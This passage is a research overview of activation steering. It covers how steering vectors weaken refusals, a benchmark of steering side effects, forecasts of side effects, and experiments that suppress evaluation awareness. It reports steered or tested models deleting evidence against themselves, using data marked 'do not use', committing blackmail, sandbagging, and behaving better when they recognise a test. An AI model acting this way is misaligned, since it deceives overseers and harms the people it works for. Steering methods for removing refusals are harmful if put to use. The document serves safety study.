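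### Telling the two causes apart

Reversing a vector can help distinguish between the explanations. If the vector weakens safety because it points against refusal, reversing it should strengthen safety, but if it does so by disrupting the model, the reversed vector should weaken safety too.

Li and Kasneci's figures allow a rough version of this test. Let Δ(α) be the change in harmful compliance at strength α. Half the difference between Δ(α) and Δ(−α) measures the part of the effect that depends on direction, and their average measures the rest. Under AutoDAN, an automated attack, strong steering raised compliance in Qwen2.5 7B by 19.6 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.1 in the other, so the part that depends on direction is about 18 points and the rest is about 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose by 29.9 points in one direction and 23.6 in the other, so the part that depends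 on direction is only about 3 points and the rest is about 27.

By this measure, overlap explains the Qwen result and disruption explains most of the Llama result. Disruption should also depend heavily on steering strength, and in Llama the damage from the reversed vectors almost disappeared when the steering was weak. However, the figures are averages over three traits, so they would hide opposite effects in different vectors. Other attacks on Llama also gave less symmetrical results, and with no attack prompt, for example, only one of the two directions did any damage.

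Shahani and Scheutz found that some level of noise produced harmful answers in every model they tested except Qwen2.5. As the noise increased, Qwen2.5 went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. But Korznikov and colleagues found that steering along fixed random directions did weaken refusals in Qwen2.5 7B. The effects of noise that changes at every step may largely cancel out, while those of a fixed direction accumulate, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

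Two further experiments would make the cause clearer. Researchers could measure how much random directions overlap with the refusal direction and check whether the harmful ones tend to point slightly against it. They could also remove this overlap from a steering vector and compare what remains with a random vector of the same length. If both weakened refusal equally, the remaining effect would probably be disruption. If the steering vector still weakened it more, it would presumably overlap with parts of refusal that researchers have not yet identified.

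What developers should do depends on whether the damage comes from overlap or disruption. They can measure overlap before anyone uses a vector, and a correction like Li and Kasneci's can reduce it. Damage from disruption depends on the steering strength, so limiting that strength would help more. In either case, developers would still need to test the steered model under attack.

### Small models and large differences

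All of these results come from open-weight models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters and the largest with 70 billion. Developers of the leading closed models use more elaborate safety training, so their models might better resist accidental damage from steering.

Size alone does not seem to make models resistant. In Li and colleagues' audit, the larger Qwen models complied less often without steering, but steering changed their behaviour more. Shahani and Scheutz found no consistent pattern with size. Gemma 7B withstood noise less well than the 2-billion-parameter version, but the newer Gemma 2 27B withstood it much better.

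The training method may matter more. Shahani and Scheutz note that Qwen2.5 went through an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which they think embedded its safeguards more deeply. This is a plausible reason for its resistance to noise, but the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the extra training. The same family also did badly in the audit of contrastive vectors, so any protection from that training was limited to noise.

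The differences between models make it hard to state a typical risk. Korznikov and colleagues' compliance rates vary more than tenfold, and depend on both the model and the steering strength. Compliance did not rise steadily with strength, because very strong steering made the replies incoherent and therefore safe under the judge's rules. A developer who steers gently may see a much smaller effect than the published one, or none on plain requests. Goyal and Daumé's results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because every model became less resistant to attacks even though they tuned their vectors to preserve refusals.

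## A benchmark for the side effects of steering

Researchers have found most side effects of steering by testing for ones they already suspected. Anthropic steered a model on abortion and then asked it about immigration, and later teams checked whether harmless vectors weakened refusals. Because each team used its own models and tests, their results cannot be compared to find which behaviours steering disturbs most. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built the *SteeringSafety* benchmark to answer that question and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They steer a model towards one goal, then measure its behaviour on a fixed list of other tests.

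### Nine perspectives and five methods

The list covers nine areas of behaviour, which the researchers call perspectives, and draws on 18 existing datasets. One perspective is the refusal of harmful requests. Two concern bias: choosing stereotyped answers, and agreeing with toxic statements about social groups. Two more concern hallucination: contradicting a text the model has been given, and inventing facts. The other four are:

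- social behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring particular brands, posing as human and prolonging conversations
- reasoning, from simple science questions to graduate-level ones
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and whether the model quietly changes a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it
- normative judgement, which covers moral dilemmas and political opinions

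The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers tried to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination. They also tried to remove refusal, to measure how easily the safeguards fail and what else changes when they do. They did not try to increase refusal, because earlier work had found that this made models refuse everything and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the side effects of steering a model to refuse more often.

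Three of the five steering methods use ordinary contrastive vectors, and the other two use the direction along which the activations vary most. Some methods add the direction to the activations, while others remove the part of each activation that lies along it.

None of the methods uses SAE features. The benchmark shows how widely the effects of activation steering can spread, but not whether, for example, an honesty feature would have fewer side effects than a contrastive vector for honesty.

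### Effectiveness and entanglement

The researchers summarise each experiment in two numbers. Let y be the model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. Effectiveness is the average, over the n datasets for the target behaviour, of the gain divided by the room left for improvement:

Effectiveness = (1/n) Σ (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

If the target score y rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.40, so effectiveness is 0.5. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 has the same effectiveness, although the gain is a quarter as large. When the goal is to remove refusal, y is the harmful-compliance rate, so higher effectiveness means a less safe model.

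Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on the m datasets for everything else:

Entanglement = √[ (1/m) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Suppose steering changes three other scores by +0.02, −0.10 and −0.26. Their squares are 0.0004, 0.0100 and 0.0676, which average 0.026, and entanglement is the square root of that, about 0.16. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If one score rose by 0.20 and another fell by 0.20, their average would be zero, but entanglement would be 0.20. Squaring also gives large changes more weight, so the fall of 0.26 accounts for 87% of the sum of the squares.

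Siu and colleagues do not divide these changes by the room for improvement. If they did, a one-point change from 99% would count as much as a rise from 0% to 100%.

### What changed when the target changed

Refusal was the easiest behaviour to change, and the most effective methods scored above 0.5 on it in Llama and Qwen. No method reached 0.2 for bias, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests. Steering hardly reduced hallucination in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about half. Even then, Llama correctly answered fewer than one in six of the questions used for tuning.

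The side effects were sometimes much larger than the intended effects. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76 percentage points. Removing refusal lowered accuracy on moral dilemmas by as much as 26 points. Steering to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25 points to the right in Llama and 28 points to the left in Gemma.

These are the extremes. The table gives entanglement across the three models and five methods, in percentage points, with the harmful share of the squared change in brackets. It leaves out the political questions because there is no agreement on whether a shift in either direction is better or worse.

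| Behaviour measured | Goal: remove refusal | Goal: reduce hallucination | Goal: reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
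| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Overall, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total but only 515 of the 990 changes. Of the rest, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Steering often improved something by accident, but the harmful changes were usually larger.

Reasoning hardly changed in the benchmark, whereas amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini had badly damaged its arithmetic. The difference could come from the models, the methods or how strongly each team steered. The benchmark's result on reasoning may therefore not hold for SAE features.

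The small changes in refusal also call for caution, because Siu and colleagues sent the harmful requests without attack prompts. Li and colleagues had found that steering vectors weaken refusals most when an attack accompanies the request. A vector could therefore do well on this benchmark and still make a model much easier to attack.

Steering methods with the same goal could have different side effects. In Llama, two methods reduced invented facts, but one also made the model more faithful to texts it was given, while the other made it less faithful. In another experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its moral judgement score by up to 21.2 points, but two of the methods that raised the score also made the model more biased and more prone to invent facts.

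Some of the measurements are rough. Each social behaviour has only about 110 prompts, and the model that judged the replies, GPT-4o, agrees only moderately well with people on such questions. Siu and colleagues recommend reading these results as trends.

About two thirds of Llama's written answers to the political questions were invalid, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted answers. A shift of 25 points therefore reflects which answer had the higher probability, and does not show that the model would argue for that position in conversation. The researchers also limited all replies to 64 tokens, which left no room for the model to reason first.

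Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause. They did not test this explanation, and a developer could not predict from it alone which behaviours will change.

### Limiting the damage with a filter or a gate

For the main results, the researchers had already taken the precaution of comparing the steered and unsteered models on ordinary instructions before choosing a direction and strength. They measured how much steering changed the probabilities for the first token of the reply, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They rejected any setting with an average above 0.1. If two words were equally likely without steering, this limit would allow their probabilities to shift to roughly 70% and 30%.

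Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The political swings were also wider. The filter takes little compute because it needs only one step of generation per prompt, but for the same reason it cannot detect a reply that begins normally and changes later.

Conditional steering can also limit the damage. Like the gate in REINS, it steers the model only on prompts whose activations pass a similarity threshold. Siu and colleagues used it in place of the filter.

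For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement. It did worse for bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, and the software often steered when it should not have. It also failed badly in one case, when it was used to stop Llama from contradicting the texts it was given. Llama then refused less often, became far more biased and did worse on moral dilemmas.

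Part of the general improvement comes from how the benchmark is built. Each dataset tests one kind of behaviour, so a gate that detects hallucination questions will leave most moral questions unsteered. Real requests mix kinds of behaviour. If a user asks for a factual summary of a moral controversy, the gate may open, and steering can then affect the moral content of the reply. The benchmark provides little evidence about side effects in such replies.

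When the goal was to remove refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. A tool that lets a developer correct one fault with few side effects can therefore make sabotage harder to notice, since a model that has lost its refusals but otherwise behaves normally would pass most other tests.

### Predicting side effects from an unsteered model

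Evaluating one steering vector on the full benchmark takes one to three hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, testing all 16,384 features of a small autoencoder would take two to six years. A developer with a large catalogue of features therefore needs a way to decide which to test first.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that checking whether two behaviours' directions point the same way is a poor way to predict whether steering one will affect the other. They steered three open models with contrastive vectors for about 50 behaviours and measured the effects on 67. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect.

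Many of these effects were asymmetric. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict such opposite effects. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal either, although Li and colleagues had found a close relationship. The results may differ because Li and colleagues measured harmful compliance under an attack prompt, whereas Ong and colleagues scored refusal in replies to ordinary and borderline requests.

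Ong and colleagues then built a better forecast from unsteered text alone. For each behaviour they trained a probe r, a simple predictor that estimates from the activations at a later layer how strongly the behaviour is present. They also trained a matrix W to estimate how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches that later layer. The predicted effect of steering with a vector v is then

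(Wv) · r

A positive result predicts more of the behaviour and a negative result predicts less. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was less good at predicting the size of the effect. How easily a behaviour generally changes was a better predictor of size, but measuring that requires steering experiments.

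### Forecasts for individual SAE features

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) applied the idea to 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured two qualities after adding each feature's direction. Stability is how consistently the feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than a set amount, divided by the size of the effect on the output. An ideal feature would have high stability and low collateral spread.

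The forecast uses only statistics available before steering. They include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often it fires, which features fire with it, and how strongly its direction would affect the output if no later layers intervened. Duan fitted a regression on some features and tested it on others. Depending on the model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features affected. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 no relationship.

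Duan also checked whether the forecast could help choose features. He used new texts to compare the features it ranked cleanest with those it ranked messiest.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
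| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved significantly on both measures. Pythia improved only in stability, and Gemma and Llama improved only in collateral spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, meaning that the feature's direction lay close to many others, but in Llama the best predictor of collateral spread was the direct effect on the output. A developer could reuse the procedure on a new model, but would have to steer with a sample of its features to refit the forecast.

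Duan's definition of a side effect is the larger problem for a safety assessment. He steered at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and counted changes only among later features that fire frequently. A feature that slightly alters many harmless concepts could therefore appear to have more side effects than one that affects only a rare feature for dangerous requests. Nobody has shown that features with low collateral spread are less likely to weaken refusals.

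*Look Before You Steer*, a workshop paper by Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), instead predicts how strongly one must steer with a feature to get a given effect. They define this as the lowest tested strength that raises a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They found that features in crowded regions usually needed less strength.

Overlap between neighbours could explain this. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of the first also moves the activation by about 2 units along the second. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, their effects add up. Khan and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma 2 9B, where the features that needed the least steering tended to have neighbours that also pointed towards refusal.

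The strongest rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.546, also in Gemma 2 9B. The strongest in Llama 3.1 8B was −0.266. The relationship was reversed in Qwen3-8B, where crowded features were less likely to reach the target at all. Among the features that did reach it, the relationship disappeared. The method can roughly rank features, but it predicted almost none of the variation in the strength required. The test for refusals looked for stock phrases and missed about 43% of refusals.

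Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but they suggest that steering with crowded features might cause more of them because it also moves neighbouring features. Duan's results for GPT-2 support this, since crowding was the best predictor of collateral spread in that model. If the same is true in larger models, the features that respond most readily to steering will also be the hardest to use without side effects. The link remains uncertain because crowding was not the best predictor of side effects in Gemma 2 2B, which both papers include.

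### Who benefits from a forecast

A safety team could use these methods to find features that respond to weak steering and test them first, but someone trying to remove safeguards could use the same ranking to avoid a long search. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make misuse easier, particularly suppressing refusals, and say they will release their code only after a safety review. But their experiments only increased refusals, so they have not shown that the ranking would help reduce them.

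A forecast of side effects could also be misused. Strong steering is often noticeable because it damages the text or changes unrelated answers. Someone who could choose features with few side effects might, for example, alter a model's political answers while leaving the rest of its behaviour intact.

Ong and colleagues think their forecast gives an attacker little, because steering already requires access to the model's internals. This argument, like the one O'Brien and colleagues make about feature steering, is weaker when a provider offers steering through an interface to a closed model. The provider may limit or monitor how many settings a user tries, and a good ranking would make each attempt more useful. The user would still need the autoencoder's weights to compute the geometry, so a provider could keep the weights private and use such a forecast only for its own testing.

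## Steering as a test: suppressing a model's sense of being evaluated

Most of the experiments described so far rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the results overstate its safety. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It may appear in the model's output, for example as a remark that a scenario looks staged, or only in its activations.

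Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of misconduct tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", Fortune (2025) reported.

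Reading a model's output is not enough to detect the problem. According to the same overview, Claude Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test without leaving any trace of this in its written reasoning. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and correctly identified current safety tests as tests. Researchers have therefore used steering to try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse.

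### How much stated awareness adds to a safety score

In May 2026, Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave open-weight models about 19 safety tests and used another model to search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. About 3–6% of replies contained such a remark, and in these replies the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest, according to a follow-up, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*.

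These figures imply a small effect on the overall score. If awareness alone made the models refuse 18 points more often in 6% of replies, it would raise the total refusal rate by only about one point. This may be an overestimate, because prompts that look like tests are often blatantly harmful, and the models might have refused them anyway. It could also be an underestimate, because it leaves out any awareness that the models did not state.

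The follow-up reduced the first problem by comparing replies to the same question. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose makers also released snapshots from its training. The link between awareness and refusal varied widely between snapshots, although reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen it. Remarks about tests became about one and a half times as common during that stage. Aranguri and Bloom had already found that such remarks nearly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning but was otherwise the same. Developers train the leading models quite differently, so it is unclear whether these findings apply to those models.

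### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an attempt to find out whether the model's unstated awareness of being evaluated was improving its behaviour. The researchers compared the final model with an early snapshot and selected four SAE features that had become more active on tests of misconduct. These features were labelled as fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. The researchers added six more features, for subjects such as fantasy and living in a simulation, and four contrastive vectors. One vector contrasted a statement that the assistant was being tested with a statement that it was talking to a user.

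The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without badly damaging the model, and discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The main test was a set of 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a chance to act unethically in its own interest, such as by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct with one direction suppressed | Misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
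|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often on the honeypots, but misconduct increased for only some of them. For most directions, the misconduct rate was either zero or between 1% and 5%.

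In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to reveal this. Without steering, the model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With the testing vector suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It wrote nothing about whether to delete them, although the unsteered model usually does write about such decisions when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or might have impaired its reasoning.

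The team also suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated in 50 automated audits, in which another model leads the conversation over many turns. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one audit, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. The steered model's bad behaviour mostly consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not pursue harmful goals of its own. No steering direction made it behave worse than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

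An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering, and its rate of misconduct on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being evaluated probably explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model had also improved in ways that did not depend on this awareness.

### Making a model behave worse to protect people

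Developers can suppress a model's sense of being evaluated to find problems that ordinary tests would miss. The operation is the same as in an attack on a safeguard, but developers do it in invented scenarios, where no real person can be harmed. If the steered model blackmails a fictional executive, they can investigate before releasing the unsteered model.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. A developer could therefore make a model look safer than it is by secretly raising this awareness during an audit.

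### Whether steering reveals misconduct or causes it

Anthropic infers that if a model misbehaves when it no longer recognizes that it is being tested, it might also misbehave in real use, where there is no test. This holds only if steering removes the model's awareness of the test and changes little else that matters. Steering along random directions can weaken refusals in open models, and vectors for character traits can change refusals too, so misconduct under steering might instead result from damage to the model's safeguards.

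Anthropic's main control was to steer with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced stated awareness less than the chosen ones did and produced no misconduct on the honeypots. If the team tried each random feature on all 100 prompts, that is no misconduct in 1,000 replies, compared with eight or nine cases in 100 for the most effective direction. Neither chance nor the size of the steering vector alone explains the result well.

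The control is not conclusive. If one in five unrelated features caused misconduct, a random selection of ten would miss all of them about 11% of the time. The random features matched the chosen SAE features in length, but not the contrastive vectors. A random feature will also usually represent something absent from the scenario, whereas some of the chosen features were active in it, and suppressing an active feature may disrupt the model more. A stricter control would use features that are equally active on the honeypots but unrelated to tests.

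Anthropic also acknowledged that its directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thought this unlikely because the contrastive prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the features did not appear to represent it. But its own bias study had shown that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to the effect of steering with it, so this argument is weaker than a direct measurement would be.

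The team also sampled ten replies to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, without steering, and looked only at those that did not mention a test. The features' activity predicted which replies contained misconduct slightly better than chance. Damage from steering can't explain this result, but the effect was so weak that awareness, as measured by these features, accounts for little of the variation in misconduct.

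Hobbhahn finds the steering results persuasive. Steering some features lowered stated awareness and increased misconduct, as he says one would expect if the model's good behaviour depended on awareness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness is not the main reason for the model's better scores. Sonnet 4.5 also improved in parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to tell a test from an identical situation in real use.

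### A bookshelf vector that changed blackmail

The AISI team that Bloom leads repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large open-weight model, in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The details here deserve some caution because they come from a second-hand account labelled as AI-generated, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The team used a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail, and compared vectors for evaluation awareness with control vectors built the same way from unrelated sentences, including a pair about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

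The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment. The model typically committed blackmail when the team steered it towards the bottom shelf, but when they steered it towards the top shelf, it often said it was in an evaluation and did not.

If reversing a vector reverses its effect, that is evidence against general disruption. It is not enough to show that the vector works through the concept it is named for, because the bookshelf vector also had opposite effects when reversed, and its label had nothing to do with blackmail or tests. The team also monitored the model's performance on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged its abilities.

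This weakens the case for Anthropic's method but does not refute it. Anthropic's random features did not cause misconduct on the honeypots, so Claude may be less susceptible to irrelevant vectors than GLM-5. Random features may also be too easy a control, since the unrelated vectors that changed GLM-5's behaviour came from contrasting sentences. According to Smith, the AISI researchers still thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real differences between behaviour in tests and in use, but wanted more evidence.

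*SteerCheck* (2026) examines what controls researchers need before they can attribute an effect to a vector's label. One of its comparisons is a vector built the same way but with randomised signs. For a contrastive vector, this would mean randomly choosing which text in each pair counts as the positive example. The new vector comes from the same material but no longer represents a consistent contrast. If it has the same effect as the original, the label does not explain the effect.

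A fall in stated awareness doesn't prove what a vector represents either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. Steering can also do damage that discarding garbled transcripts doesn't remove. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that vectors derived from one narrow task could make models misbehave on unrelated tasks, and that their replies were sometimes more coherent than those of models made to misbehave by fine-tuning.

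### Separating awareness from refusal

Li and colleagues had removed the overlap with refusal from their steering vectors to see how much of the damage that overlap caused. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with neurons, the individual units inside a layer. They suppressed neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it might be in a test. Stated awareness had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across QwQ-32B and three versions of Olmo 3, and it fell to at most 1.4% in each. Suppressing an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

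In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in replies that would not have mentioned a test. The absence of remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall. The team then suppressed the neurons again while leaving their contribution along the refusal direction unchanged. Stated awareness of being tested stayed low, but about half of the lost refusals returned.

Suppose the original intervention had reduced refusals by 20 percentage points. Losing the remarks would account for at most two of those points, and the direct overlap with refusal would account for about ten. The other eight or so might come from the loss of unstated awareness or from something else the neurons do. An evaluator could not tell which, and would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to lost awareness.

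However, the overlap may not be an artefact, because the same neurons contribute to both awareness and refusal in the unaltered model. A real request that does not look like a test might therefore activate them less and be refused less often. The experiment does not measure the size of this effect, so the steered model's refusal rate does not predict the rate in real use.

Feng and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether unstated awareness had fallen. When they suppressed a larger set of neurons and measured awareness before the model began to reason, the awareness score fell by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for random neurons, so more than half of the fall may not depend on which neurons they chose. In a smaller experiment, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* tested whether a direction for awareness in Llama 3.1 8B also drives deliberate underperformance. The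 direction distinguished test prompts from real ones fairly well but did not detect sabotage.

### When awareness makes a model less safe

Suppressing a model's awareness of being evaluated will not always make it behave worse, because it can have different beliefs about what a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about harmful requests. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Suppressing both beliefs at once could raise or lower compliance, depending on which belief was more common.

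Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered test awareness in three open models and found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. Steering towards awareness made the models carry out more harmful tasks when those tasks were hypothetical. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. A developer who reports that suppressing awareness had no average effect may therefore have missed opposite effects on different tasks, or measured the wrong kind of awareness.

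### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and, in 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing the testing vector moderately increased misconduct in automated audits and reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Random controls and the other awareness vectors had much smaller effects.

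The comparison with random controls is again evidence against general damage as the explanation. The weak results for the other awareness vectors show little about how the model would behave without stated awareness, because those vectors barely reduced it.

Anthropic also looked for unstated awareness more directly in Opus 4.6, using a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool detected awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. It also detected awareness in 4% of material from real use, so the weakest of these results may be noise. The detection rate changed as predicted when researchers steered awareness and when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that steering affects awareness, but it does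 not rule out other effects.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness of being evaluated than in earlier models. The model's activations also appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects" but considered the trend worth watching closely.

### Making the test harder to recognise

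Researchers can also change the test instead of the model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to print a marker when it registers a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and prompts worked better than steering vectors. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

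UK AISI has tried to build tests that models cannot recognise. While testing whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, it developed a tool that simulates realistic working environments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the tool's transcripts from real deployment data. Nobody alters the model's activations in such a test, so damage from steering cannot explain misconduct. If an unsteered model misbehaved there about as often as a steered one did in an obviously artificial version, that would be good evidence that steering had revealed a real tendency.

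Realistic tests have limits too. Souly and her co-authors list evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios among the remaining limitations of their study. The most serious situations are among the hardest to stage convincingly. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to give confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

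## Two steering interfaces offered to developers

In the experiments described so far, researchers steered models they controlled. In 2024 two companies offered the same kind of control to outside developers. Anthropic let a small group of testers steer Claude, a closed model that outsiders could otherwise use only through text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold access to steerable versions of open-weight Llama models. Korznikov and colleagues later used Goodfire's service in their case study.

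### Anthropic's test with selected developers

About a month after Golden Gate Claude, Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, told software engineers that a few testers were already using a steering API (*What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, 2024). The testers could find features for particular attributes and turn them up or down from their own software. Albert hoped to offer the API to more developers "in the very near future". The first testers had these controls before October 2024, when Anthropic published its measurements of how steering affects bias and reported that a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect.

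On the sign-up form for its Beta Steering API, Anthropic asked applicants who they were and how they would use it, and warned that it could not admit everyone. Those it admitted could steer with a subset of Claude's features. They also received documentation, example code and possibly a place in a Slack channel with the Anthropic team. In return, they agreed to these conditions:

- They would not use the API in production systems or in apps for customers.
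- They would not attempt to use steering to cause harm or to bypass Claude's ethical training.
- Anthropic could monitor what they did with the API.
- Anthropic could revoke their access at any time and for any reason.

The first condition protected the general public the most, because it kept steered replies away from people who didn't know about the steering. It also limited the damage from undiscovered side effects.

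The ban on harmful use covered only deliberate attempts. Turning up a harmless feature can weaken a model's refusals, and a tester who weakened them this way by accident would have broken no rule. Read literally, the ban also stopped testers from finding such problems by deliberately checking whether a feature weakened Claude's safeguards. Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions, but the form lists none.

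The form also does not explain how Anthropic chose the subset of features. The catalogue it had published included features for scam emails, racial slurs and biological weapons. Leaving those out would have been an obvious precaution, but it would not have prevented harmful effects from steering features that seem harmless.

Monitoring use and revoking access are more effective with a closed model than with an open one. Every request passed through Anthropic's servers with its steering settings, so the company could have compared the settings with the replies and noticed when a feature began to produce unexpected output. In the form, Anthropic reserved the right to monitor but did not commit to doing so. A tester who lost access could not have continued elsewhere, because testers never received the model itself.

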